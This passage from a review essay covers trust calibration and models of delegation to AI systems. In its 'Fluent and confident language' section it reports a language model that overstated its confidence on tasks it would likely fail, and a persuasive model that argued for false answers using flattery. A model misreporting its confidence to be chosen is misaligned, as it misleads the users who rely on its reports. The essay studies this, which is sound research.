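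A defender of contracts could partly answer this objection by saying that the tool fulfilled the wrong contract. It found the shortest path when the hiker needed a safe one, and an explicit contract would have exposed the difference. But a contract can cover only the dangers someone has thought of, and in the fog the hiker may not know that the left path lacks trees or think to ask about shelter.

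Even when a correct answer exists, users may never learn it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked repeatedly with an adviser. Participants adjusted to the quality of its advice only when the experimenters told them whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This problem is easier to solve than the hiker's, because a designer can sometimes supply the missing feedback.

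### What decision theory can settle

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what a decision needs before anyone can call it good or bad. There must be something uncertain about the world, such as whether a flight will be late. The person sees some information about it, such as a model's prediction, and chooses an action. A scoring rule then gives a value to each action in each possible state of the world. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

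a_opt = argmax_a E[S(a, θ)]

Here a is an action, θ is the state of the world, S is the score, and the expectation uses the probabilities the person could work out from the information provided.

Suppose a traveller gains 1 point for booking a flight that is on time, loses 3 for booking one that is late, and gets 0 for not booking. She knows that 20% of the flights the model predicts will be on time are late. Booking one of these flights is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so she should book, and her decision is right even if the flight turns out to be late. If 30% of them were late, booking would be worth −0.2 points on average and she should not book. The scoring rule therefore determines how accurate these predictions must be before she should act on them, which here is more than 75%.

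A head injury does not show that the hiker chose badly, just as a late flight does not show that the traveller did. But to calculate the best choice, the hiker would still need the probability of a fall on each path and a way to weigh an injury against an hour saved.

According to Hullman and colleagues, the theory applies to a study when participants face some uncertainty and researchers can score all their decisions consistently. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI and found that 39 met both criteria. The other seven were about perceptions, such as whether a system seemed fair, or matters of taste, such as film recommendations. All 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one experimental condition.

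Benk and Sokol think this finding supports them because it shows how often researchers leave the decision problem underspecified. But it supports their opponents about as well, because most of the studies did have a correct answer. The flaw was in what researchers told participants, which better instructions could fix.

The two sides concede a good deal to each other. Hullman and colleagues accept that people often do things for their own sake, such as voting to feel like a good citizen, and that such motives are very hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They say that researchers who study what people value are doing descriptive work and should not conclude that anyone decided badly. To connect the two kinds of research, they suggest that one study could find out what people in some setting care about, and a later study could use the result as its scoring rule.

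Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful when the problem is well defined, and they say the same of the decision-theoretic measure of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). But they object to treating all other research as merely descriptive, because this would rule out the settings that interest them most. They propose judging a decision by how well the person framed it and chose a strategy, though they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after the head injury, however sound the reasoning.

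The main disagreement is about how many real decisions resemble booking a flight, and neither paper measures this. Large decisions often contain small ones. A hiker might ask a tool how long a path is or how often it rains within the hour, and both questions have correct answers. The hiker could have appropriate trust in the tool's answers and still not know what to do.

### A moral relationship, or only reliance

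Some critics think a performance figure would leave out what matters for trust, even for a well-defined problem. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, see trust as a moral relationship and deny that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards makes a system trustworthy. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, someone who uses an AI system enters an indirect relationship with the people who build, deploy and regulate it, and those people owe the user honesty and respect. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may therefore reasonably distrust a system that complies with every formal principle.

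Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their approach with a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help define success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays to treatment. They would also watch for unwanted effects, such as doctors growing tired of the system's alerts. Patients could limit the reuse of their data without penalty. If an update made the advice inaccurate, the developers could go back to the last stable version.

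This is an illustration rather than a trial, so it does not show that patients would trust such a system more. Because the agreed criteria are mostly performance figures, the approach is largely compatible with contracts, and it also specifies who should write them, which contracts leave open. But a company could impose the same criteria without consulting anyone, and its system could score just as well. The scores would not reflect the difference in how the company had treated the patients.

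In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2020) also thinks that trust is a moral matter, but concludes that machines can have no part in it. Hatherley compares two men who both rely on someone, though only the second trusts the person he relies on. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and relies on her to do so again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has supported him for 15 years, confident that she will help.

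Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways. Russell Hardin thinks that to trust someone, we must believe that they take our interests into account because the interests are ours. Annette Baier and Karen Jones emphasise goodwill. Others say that we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Hatherley argues that AI meets none of these conditions, because it has no motives and it would make no sense to blame it for missing a fatal illness. We can similarly be sure that the sun will rise tomorrow without trusting it to. Hatherley therefore prefers the term "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI".

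Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions, but keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to it and can feel betrayed by it. That is a good reason to study the feeling, but attributing intentions to a machine does not give it any. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the view that trusting an AI, for instance to give medical advice, could mean more than relying on it as we rely on a boat to stay afloat. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò try to explain the difference by defining trust in a medical AI as relying on it without continuing to update one's beliefs about how trustworthy it is. Hatherley replies in *Data over dialogue* (2025) that their only explicit reason for this definition is that it lets them conclude that we can trust medical AI. The definition also oddly implies that one person could come to trust another just by no longer watching their house.

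The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and think that artefacts can have obligations because they have functions. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations. They think trust makes sense only towards something it is appropriate to treat as a person, and they take no position on whether an AI could be one. They note that the AI company Anthropic writes about its model Claude much as if it were a person, so the company can consistently ask whether Claude is honest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be safe because it lacked agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that such a system could be reliable, like a calculator, but not honest or dishonest.

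If Hatherley is right, researchers can still compare a system's success rate with the user's estimate of it, but they are studying whether people know how reliable a machine is. Benevolence and integrity would belong to the people who make and run the system. Amugongo and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also worry that calling machines trustworthy can hide the responsibility of humans and institutions. On either view, a patient who wants an apology or compensation for an AI system's misdiagnosis should seek it from the hospital or the developer.

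## How people estimate a system's trustworthiness

The commuter can't look up how often her navigation system will get her to work on time, so she has to estimate it. In models of delegation, P_auto is the system's actual probability of success and P_trust is the user's estimate of it. For the commuter, these are 0.9 and 0.6. She may start from the look of the app or a colleague's opinion, then revise her estimate as she sees results. But if her estimate is so low that she stops using the system, she gets no more results to revise it with.

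### From cues to an estimate

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to describe how people estimate a system's trustworthiness. The model borrows from psychological theories of how we judge one another's personalities. We can't directly observe how extraverted someone is, so we infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Users can't directly observe a system's actual trustworthiness either, so they infer it from cues such as test results, error messages or the maker's logo.

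According to the model, an accurate estimate needs cues that are *relevant*, meaning they vary with the system's trustworthiness, and *available* to the user. The user must then *detect* them and *utilise* them, which means interpreting them correctly and giving them the right weight.

One of their examples is an AI system that classifies melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. Suppose a woman with dark skin wants to check a mole and requires at least 90% accuracy. The system isn't good enough for her, and the most relevant cue is the figure for dark skin. If the developer has never published it, the cue is unavailable. If it appears only behind a faint link, she may not detect it. The app might instead show only its overall accuracy, which would be 93.5% if nine in ten of the test images showed light skin. She would misinterpret this cue if she thought it applied to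 her. She might also judge the app by how human it seems, which is probably irrelevant because a developer can give any system a human manner.

She could also ask other people. Schlicker and colleagues call what they tell her a *secondary cue*, because it comes from someone else's assessment and not from the system. Secondary cues save effort, and most users lack the expertise to judge technical documentation. But these cues also pass on other people's standards and mistakes. A neighbour with light skin may honestly recommend the app, and a certifier may have seen only the figures the developer chose to provide.

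The model is a conceptual proposal. It lists where an estimate can go wrong but doesn't predict how much weight people will give each cue. It also defines actual trustworthiness relative to the user's own standards. If the woman lowered her standard from 90% to 75%, the app would, oddly, become trustworthy for her, though it would be wrong just as often. A plain success rate avoids this problem because it would remain 80% regardless of her standard.

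### Learning from results

Users who keep working with a system can learn from its record. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw the aid's answer and the correct one, and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. On average, the students' estimates followed these changes, but slowly and incompletely.

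Strickland and colleagues compared several theories of how the students learned. A simple one is the *delta rule*:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The version that fitted best overall uses two such estimates, one slow and one fast. The person relies on the slow estimate unless the fast one differs from it by more than a threshold, which suggests that the system has changed.

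In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38, and the average threshold was 0.35. Suppose the commuter learns with these averages, starts at 60%, and is late three mornings in a row. Her slow estimate falls to 58%, 56% and 55%, while her fast one falls to 37%, 23% and 14%. On the third morning the gap exceeds 35 points, so she switches to the fast estimate and her trust drops from 56% to 14%. One punctual morning then raises the fast estimate to 47%, which is within 35 points of the slow one, so she switches back to the slow estimate, now 56%.

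Not everyone learned like this. When the aid's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered, a model with no learning best described 47% of the students whose data clearly favoured one model. A theory that weighs all past results equally, however old, best described at most 9% in any condition.

A single error may reduce trust more when a machine makes it than when a person does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) give the example of a driver who leaves their normal route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would forgive themselves for this mistake, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made it. This is called *algorithm aversion*, and the evidence for it is mixed. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people make a series of forecasts with advice, and did not find algorithm aversion immediately after bad advice from an otherwise good adviser.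 In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), showing people the outcomes tended to raise their trust over time, although a bad experience lowered it. Even if each error lowers trust, a good system may make few enough errors to gain trust overall.

Lost trust can be slow to return, however. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display. Participants gave a first estimate, usually saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then learned the truth. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the recommendation:

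weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Someone who estimates 50% blue, sees a recommendation of 54% and settles on 52% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The recommendations were accurate at first, then much less accurate, then as accurate as before. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Recommendations | Error of first estimate | Error of recommendation | Error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
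|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Degraded | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

When the recommendations became accurate again, participants gave them less weight than at the start. Their first estimates had improved slightly, which could justify some of the difference, but their second estimates had gotten worse. In both accurate phases, they would have done better to adopt the recommendation outright.

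Love and colleagues suggest a reason why trust is easier to lose than to regain. People who expect every recommendation to be close to the truth can see from one bad miss that their expectation is wrong. But one good recommendation is weaker evidence against an expectation of erratic advice, because an erratic adviser is sometimes right.

The averaging in the paper's title combines a person's own estimate with the recommendation, not past results with each other. A fixed average best described 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last, although only 36 in both. Most people in each phase therefore did not seem to treat disagreement with the recommendation as a sign that either they or the machine was wrong. When the first degraded recommendation appeared, the mean weight participants gave it fell only from 0.59 to 0.50. The weight fell much further once they had seen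 how wrong the recommendations were.

### Expectations carried from one task to another

People use the same AI system for many tasks, and its record on one may affect what they expect on the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time at detecting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

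When participants' estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis. This may be partly because optimistic people give high estimates on every task, since each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting estimate about eight points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' reported beliefs. Because the order was random, this suggests that participants' experience on one task influenced their estimate at the start of the next.

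Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task may well be good in general, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. Carrying over an expectation does more harm if the user fails to correct it.

Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, required. To work out how far they should have moved, the researchers asked how their estimates would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 50% and says she would move to 60% or 40% is treating her first opinion as if it rested on four earlier answers, two of them right. One more right answer makes three out of five, or 60%, and Bayes' rule determines every later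 step in the same way. The true shortfall may be smaller, because careless answers to the hypothetical questions would make people look slower to update than they were.

A person can learn this slowly and still be strongly influenced by recent results, as people were in the ship experiments. If someone's first opinion was worth four answers and she always learns at a rate of 0.03, she adjusts her opinion less than Bayes' rule requires for roughly the first 29 results, so ten trials would show only the slowness. After those 29 or so, she adjusts it too much, because by then each new result should hardly matter.

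A system's errors on one task can also affect whether people delegate another to it. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people forecast how much water two fictional crops needed. For the easy crop, participants received a hint to focus on wind speed and ignore temperature. For the hard crop, they had to find the pattern themselves. They studied 20 rounds of the AI's past forecasts and made ten practice forecasts with feedback. In ten paid rounds, they then decided for each crop whether to use their own forecast or the AI's, which they couldn't see.

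The table shows how often participants delegated a crop for which the AI's forecasts were the best possible. Only the AI's performance on the other crop differs between columns. Because the weather's effects varied randomly, even the best possible forecasts were off, either by a little in every round or by a lot in about one round in five.

| Crop | Random variation | Delegated when AI was good at both crops | Delegated when AI made systematic errors on the other crop |
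|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop made people less willing to delegate the easy one, which hurt them because the AI forecast the easy crop much better than they did on average. The small drop from 78% to 73% could be due to chance. The rise from 71% to 82% surprised the researchers. Participants in that condition also had more confidence in the AI's forecasts for the hard crop, perhaps because its errors on the easy crop made it seem specialized in the hard one.

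These changes in delegation don't always reflect changes in P_trust. With large, occasional variation, errors on the hard crop did not significantly change participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop, but participants delegated the easy crop less often. They also rated the system as less trustworthy in general. The two tasks were similar, so some participants may have formed one opinion of the AI's skill at forecasting irrigation. Biswas and colleagues found carry-over between less similar tasks.

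The type of random error had little effect on its own. When the AI was good at both crops, participants delegated about as often with small, constant errors as with large, occasional ones. After the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers, participants delegated the hard crop more when the errors were constant. Erlei and colleagues attribute this to lower self-confidence, because constant variation made it harder for people to find their own rule.

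A new version of an AI model raises a similar problem, since it may be better at some tasks and worse at others. There is little direct evidence on whether users revise their estimates when this happens. The students in the ship experiments were slow to notice unannounced changes even though they saw every result. Announcing a change may help users notice it faster. In five studies with 1,167 people, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning, meaning that its predictions became more accurate over time. But gradual improvement differs from replacement, and a label that raises trust will mislead people if the new version is worse at what they need.

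### Fluent and confident language

With language models, the wording of each answer is also a cue. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers instructed a model to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false. In one experiment, students discussed four questions with it and learned the right answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, the model always argued against the student's initial answer. It persuaded 95% of the students if it had been right all four times, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. The researchers had chosen a fifth question that each student was unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

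After this last conversation, students' average confidence in their answers had risen from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy had gone from 51% to 47%. Accuracy was unlikely to rise much, because the model argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

The students had noticed the model's record. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had been wrong, and the average was 5.6 among those it had misled on the first four questions and 3.0 among those it had given correct answers. Many of them therefore accepted an answer from a model they considered unreliable. Persuasive language may affect people's view of a particular answer more than their estimate of the system.

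Conversations were also more persuasive than a bare statement that the model recommended answer A, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluent or confident wording, because a conversation also contains arguments. Researchers would have to keep the arguments the same and vary only how confident they sound.

A model's stated confidence could be an excellent cue. If a system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the user can adopt that figure as her P_trust. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows how this can fail when the system gains from being chosen. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate. Honest reporting can't last in this model because a user who assumes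 that reports are honest attributes failures to bad luck, so the agent can claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty.

They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. The users were simulated, so this shows how the cue can lose its relevance, not how people respond to it. A user who knows that the agent exaggerates can discount a high report, but if the agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, she can't use it to tell them apart.

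### Under-trust that sustains itself

A commuter estimates that a navigation system would get her to work on time six mornings in ten. Her own routes get her there on time seven mornings in ten, so she uses those. The system would succeed nine mornings in ten, but she never uses it, so she doesn't find this out and her estimate stays at six. If she had estimated nine in ten for a poor system, she would have used it, arrived late and lowered her estimate.

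This can happen even to people who start with an open mind. Suppose 1,000 commuters who arrive on time on 70% of mornings by their own routes try a system whose routes get them there on time on 80%. Each tries it for five mornings and keeps it only if they are on time on at least four. By chance alone, about 263 of them will be on time on three mornings or fewer and give up a system that is better than their own routes. About 328 will be on time on all five and may think the system never fails, but they will keep using it and eventually see it fail.

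*The Hot Stove Effect* explains that learners who avoid whatever seems bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Researchers call this bias the *hot stove effect*. It remains even when learners choose the worse-looking option less often instead of avoiding it, and it also affects most learners who follow Bayes' rule. A study described in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* applies this idea to algorithm aversion. People who don't follow an algorithm's recommendations miss chances to observe its accuracy, so their apparent dislike of algorithms may come partly from not having learned how accurate they are.

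Whether an experiment can detect this depends on what it shows participants after they choose.

| What the user sees | Where | What happens to an under-trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's result every time | Biswas and colleagues; Strickland and colleagues | She sees it succeed without relying on it, and can correct her estimate |
| No results | Paid rounds in Erlei and colleagues | She can't correct her estimate, and neither can an over-trusting user |
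| The AI's result only after delegating | The model of Arghal and colleagues | She can't correct her estimate, but an over-trusting user can |

Biswas and colleagues showed participants every result so they could measure how people respond to the same evidence. Even a participant who never delegated saw the AI answer ten questions in each task. Outside the laboratory, she might have learned nothing about the AI's performance, so the experiment probably makes under-trust look easier to correct than it is. Erlei and colleagues showed participants the AI's record during training and then withheld all results, which keeps estimates fairly stable but prevents over-trust and under-trust from developing differently.

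The missing evidence can also lead users to trust a system more than they should. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, an agent that expects to fail may protect its reputation for the next task by reporting low confidence, because the user then does the current task herself and never sees the agent fail.

In some everyday uses, people can learn about a system without relying on it. A radiologist who reads a scan alone can later compare the AI's stored answer with the biopsy result. The commuter can't check a route she didn't drive, but she could try the system occasionally on mornings when being late matters little.

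## Trust modelled as a choice to delegate

Whether a commuter follows her navigation system depends on her opinion of both the system's routes and her own. Suppose she thinks her own routes work seven mornings in ten and the system's work six, so she drives her own way. If she thought her own routes worked only five mornings in ten, she would follow the system, though her opinion of it would be the same. Several models of delegation start from this comparison, and researchers can use them to infer something about people's trust in a system from their choices, without asking them about it.

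### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray linked operators' use of automation to the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in doing the job by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes the experiments behind this idea. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant that developed faults, and chose how much of the work to leave to three automatic controllers. In one experiment, trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's individual bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the controllers. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so part of that figure reflects those attitudes rather than opinions of these particular controllers.

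Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into a mathematical model:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

In this model, trust moves gradually towards what the operator currently believes the automation can do. With Gao and Lee's settings, it covers half the remaining distance at each step. An operator using the automation changes to manual control only when their preference for automation falls below −0.27, and changes back only when it rises above 0.27.

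Suppose an operator is using the automation, with trust of 0.90 and self-confidence of 0.75. A fault then lowers her belief about what the automation can do to 0.50. Her trust drops to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 over the next three steps, so after one step she trusts the automation less than herself. But even when her trust has fallen to 0.50, trust minus self-confidence is only −0.25, which is not enough to make her switch to manual control without the random fluctuations that the model also includes.

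The threshold has a large effect on how well the model fits. Gao and Lee compared the model's predictions with data from 24 people who ran the simulated plant and tended to spend a whole four-minute trial in either automatic or manual control. In one condition, the model accounted for 79% of the variance with the threshold and 6% without it. If the model is right, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are within 27 points of each other may be using the automation mainly because she was using it before. However, Gao and Lee chose the threshold partly to fit these data, and every trial began in automatic mode. People are probably less likely to stick with their previous choice when they are asked to choose afresh for each task.

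### From a degree of trust to a decision

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust the "mental counter-part of delegation". In their theory, a person delegates by making someone else's action part of her own plan. To do this, she must believe that the other party can and will perform the action. She must also believe that she depends on the other party, either because she cannot manage alone or because she does better with help. The commuter's comparison between the system's routes and her own is a simple example of this last belief.

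Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of several beliefs, which they assume are independent. Suppose a woman wants a courier to deliver a parcel by five o'clock. She is 90% sure that he is able to, 90% sure that he will try, and 80% sure that the traffic will let him. Her degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Trust can take any value from 0 to 1, but she must either hand over the parcel or keep it. Another customer with the same degree of trust might keep it, because people differ in how much risk they accept. They therefore recognise a kind of over-confidence in which someone judges the other party correctly but risks too much on a low probability of success. If appropriate trust means a correct estimate, this person's trust is appropriate and only the decision is bad.

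The paper's title is a reply to the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to a description of someone accepting a risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. But a father who wonders whether a young man will see his daughter home safely asks what the man is like rather than how probable it is. The right remedy can also differ when the probability is the same. If the woman thinks the courier is excellent but the roads are blocked, she might choose another time of day, whereas if she thinks the roads are clear but the courier is careless, she needs another courier.

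The models in the rest of this section treat trust as such a probability. This is enough to judge a single choice by its likely result, which depends on how often the system succeeds, not why. The reasons behind a user's estimate matter more to a designer who wants to change it. For example, a doctor who doubts an AI system only on blurred scans needs sharper scans, but one who doubts it on every scan needs to see its track record.

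### Four probabilities

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, describe a choice between a person and a system with four probabilities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_auto | The system's probability of success at the task |
| P_trust | The user's estimate of P_auto |
| P_man | The user's own probability of success, working manually |
| P̂_man | The user's estimate of P_man, which is her self-confidence |

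They start from the usual definition, which compares P_trust with P_auto. But P_trust is a belief, and measuring it is difficult. Questionnaires interrupt the work, and physiological measures such as heart rate usually require special equipment. Okamura and Yamada therefore change the definitions:

Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

A user over-trusts the system if she thinks it is better than she is when it is worse, and under-trusts it if she thinks it is worse when it is better.

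Each definition combines a comparison of two beliefs with a comparison of two facts. Okamura and Yamada infer how the beliefs compare from the user's choice, without measuring either one. If she delegates, they conclude that P_trust > P̂_man, and if she does the task herself, they conclude the opposite. To compare the facts, they need to know only whether the person or the system is more likely to succeed, which a designer can estimate from practice trials or from what is known about the system's sensors and algorithms.

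| The user's choice | The system is better | The user is better |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | Appropriate | Over-trust |
| Does the task herself | Under-trust | Appropriate |

A computer could apply this table while people work. In a self-driving car, for example, a touch sensor on the steering wheel could show whether the driver has left the driving to the car.

Judging whether a user trusts a system appropriately requires comparing the system's actual performance with that particular user's. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, people looked for potholes with the help of a drone, which the researchers assumed was better than the participants in good weather and worse in bad weather. This may be true for the average participant but not for everyone. If a system is right 90% of the time and the average person 75%, someone who is right 95% of the time should do the task herself. A test based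 on the average would wrongly count her choice as under-trust.

### Right choices from wrong estimates

Ana and Ben check invoices for mistakes and can hand any invoice to an AI system instead. The system judges 90% of invoices correctly, and Ana and Ben each judge 75% correctly when they work alone.

Ana believes that the system is right 76% of the time and that she is right 75% of the time. She delegates, which is the better choice, so her trust is appropriate by the revised definitions, even though her estimate of the system is 14 points too low. Ben knows that the system is right 90% of the time but believes that he is right 95% of the time. He checks the invoices himself because he overestimates his own accuracy, so he counts as under-trusting the system even though his estimate of it is exactly right.

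The two ways of judging trust can give opposite results. Suppose the system is right on 60% of invoices from a new supplier. Cleo checks 75% of these correctly, but she believes that she is right 50% of the time and the system 55%, so she delegates. She has handed over work she would do more accurately herself, even though she underestimates the system's accuracy.

| Clerk | System: actual, believed | Clerk: actual, believed | Choice | Judged by estimate of the system | Judged by choice |
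|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90%, 76% | 75%, 75% | Delegates | Under-trust | Appropriate |
| Ben | 90%, 90% | 75%, 95% | Checks alone | Appropriate | Under-trust |
| Cleo | 60%, 55% | 75%, 50% | Delegates | Under-trust | Over-trust |

A delegation choice therefore shows whether the user has ranked herself and the system correctly, but not whether her estimate of the system matches its trustworthiness. Okamura and Yamada wanted to warn people who were about to choose poorly, and a ranking is enough for that. Ben and Cleo would both benefit from such a warning.

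But a manager can't tell from the choice alone what the warning should contain. A manager who sees Ben ignoring the system might show him its excellent record, which he already knows. Ben needs to see how many mistakes he makes himself. If Cleo's manager concluded that she overrated the system and criticised it to her, she might lower an estimate that was already too low, and would then make the right choice for the wrong reason. To tell these cases apart, the manager would have to ask each clerk for both estimates.

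### Effort and stakes

Even a user with perfect estimates may have good reason to delegate to a system that is less accurate than she is. Reviewing an invoice by hand takes time and concentration, and she may accept a few more errors to save the effort.

We can work out how many more. Suppose a success is worth G and a failure costs L, whoever does the task. Delegating costs the user c_auto in effort, and working manually costs her c_man. By her own estimates, the expected value of delegating is

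P_trust × G − (1 − P_trust) × L − c_auto = P_trust × (G + L) − L − c_auto

and the expected value of doing the task herself is

P̂_man × G − (1 − P̂_man) × L − c_man = P̂_man × (G + L) − L − c_man

She should delegate when the first value is higher. The −L appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

P_trust − P̂_man > (c_auto − c_man) / (G + L)

If both options take the same effort, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to P_trust > P̂_man. A cautious person and a risk-taker with the same estimates should then make the same choice, because both options lead to the same success or the same failure and differ only in how likely each result is. Personal thresholds for risk matter more when the alternative to delegating is not attempting the task.

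Suppose a correct judgement earns a clerk 10 points, a mistake loses her 10, and doing the work by hand takes effort worth 2 points more than delegating. The right-hand side is −2/20, or −0.10, so she should delegate even to a system she believes is up to 10 percentage points less reliable than she is. If she is right 75% of the time and the system 70%, delegating is worth 7 − 3 = 4 points on average, and doing the work herself is worth 7.5 − 2.5 − 2 = 3 points. She is right to delegate, but the four-probability framework counts her as over-trusting the system, even if all her estimates are accurate.

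Higher stakes make her less likely to delegate to a worse system just to save effort. If a success earned 100 points and a failure lost 100, saving the same effort would justify delegating only if the system were less than one percentage point less likely to succeed than she is. If the gain and loss were 1 point each, she should delegate whatever she thinks of the system. An experiment that pays very little for correct answers may therefore measure how tedious the task is more than it measures trust.

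Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a similar rule for people who decide whether to accept an AI system's recommendation. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the task oneself costs λ. A person who is right with probability a should accept the recommendation if the system's confidence in it is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

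In one example, the person never makes a mistake, and the model subtracts 1 for a wrong decision and 0.5 when the person solves the task. This person should still accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right.

Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may also use automation to finish sooner or reduce their workload, and they propose multiplying P_man by a coefficient γ to allow for this. γ is below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task by hand, perhaps because she is busy with something else, and above 1 for someone who would rather do it. For the clerk who is right 75% of the time, a γ of 0.87 has nearly the same effect as the payoff rule, since 0.87 × 0.75 is about 0.65. A system that is right 70% of the time is above this adjusted figure, so delegating to it no longer counts as over-trust. Her choice to delegate now implies only that P_trust is higher than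 γ × P̂_man.

The two rules differ more when the task changes, because γ multiplies the clerk's accuracy while the payoff rule subtracts points from it. On a harder task that she gets right 40% of the time, the same γ allows a system about 5 points worse than she is, whereas the payoff rule still allows 10. Researchers who estimated γ on the easier task would therefore misjudge some of her choices on the harder one, even if the effort and the stakes were identical. They would also have to estimate γ again whenever the stakes changed. The advantage of γ is that they can estimate it from people's choices, without deciding how many points an hour of tedious work is worth.

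### Motives other than trust

If people followed the simple rule exactly, they would always delegate when they rated the system above themselves and never when they rated it below. Biswas and colleagues found a much looser connection in an experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions that also recorded self-confidence. When they analysed both estimates together, the odds of delegating were about 1.2 times as high when a participant's estimate of the AI was 10 points higher, and about 0.86 times as high when their estimate of themselves was 10 points higher. For a participant who was equally likely to delegate or not, these differences would change the probability of delegating from 50% to about 55% and 46% respectively.

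Both effects are in the direction the rule predicts. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter more than self-confidence, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each effect, so the two may well be equally strong. The looseness has several possible causes. For example, participants may have reported their estimates carelessly or had reasons for their choices unrelated to accuracy.

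A person may delegate a task to save time rather than because they trust the system. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, an automatic inspection took about 10 seconds and a manual one about 15, and participants had to finish within a time limit. A participant could have preferred the automatic inspection just for the roughly five seconds it saved.

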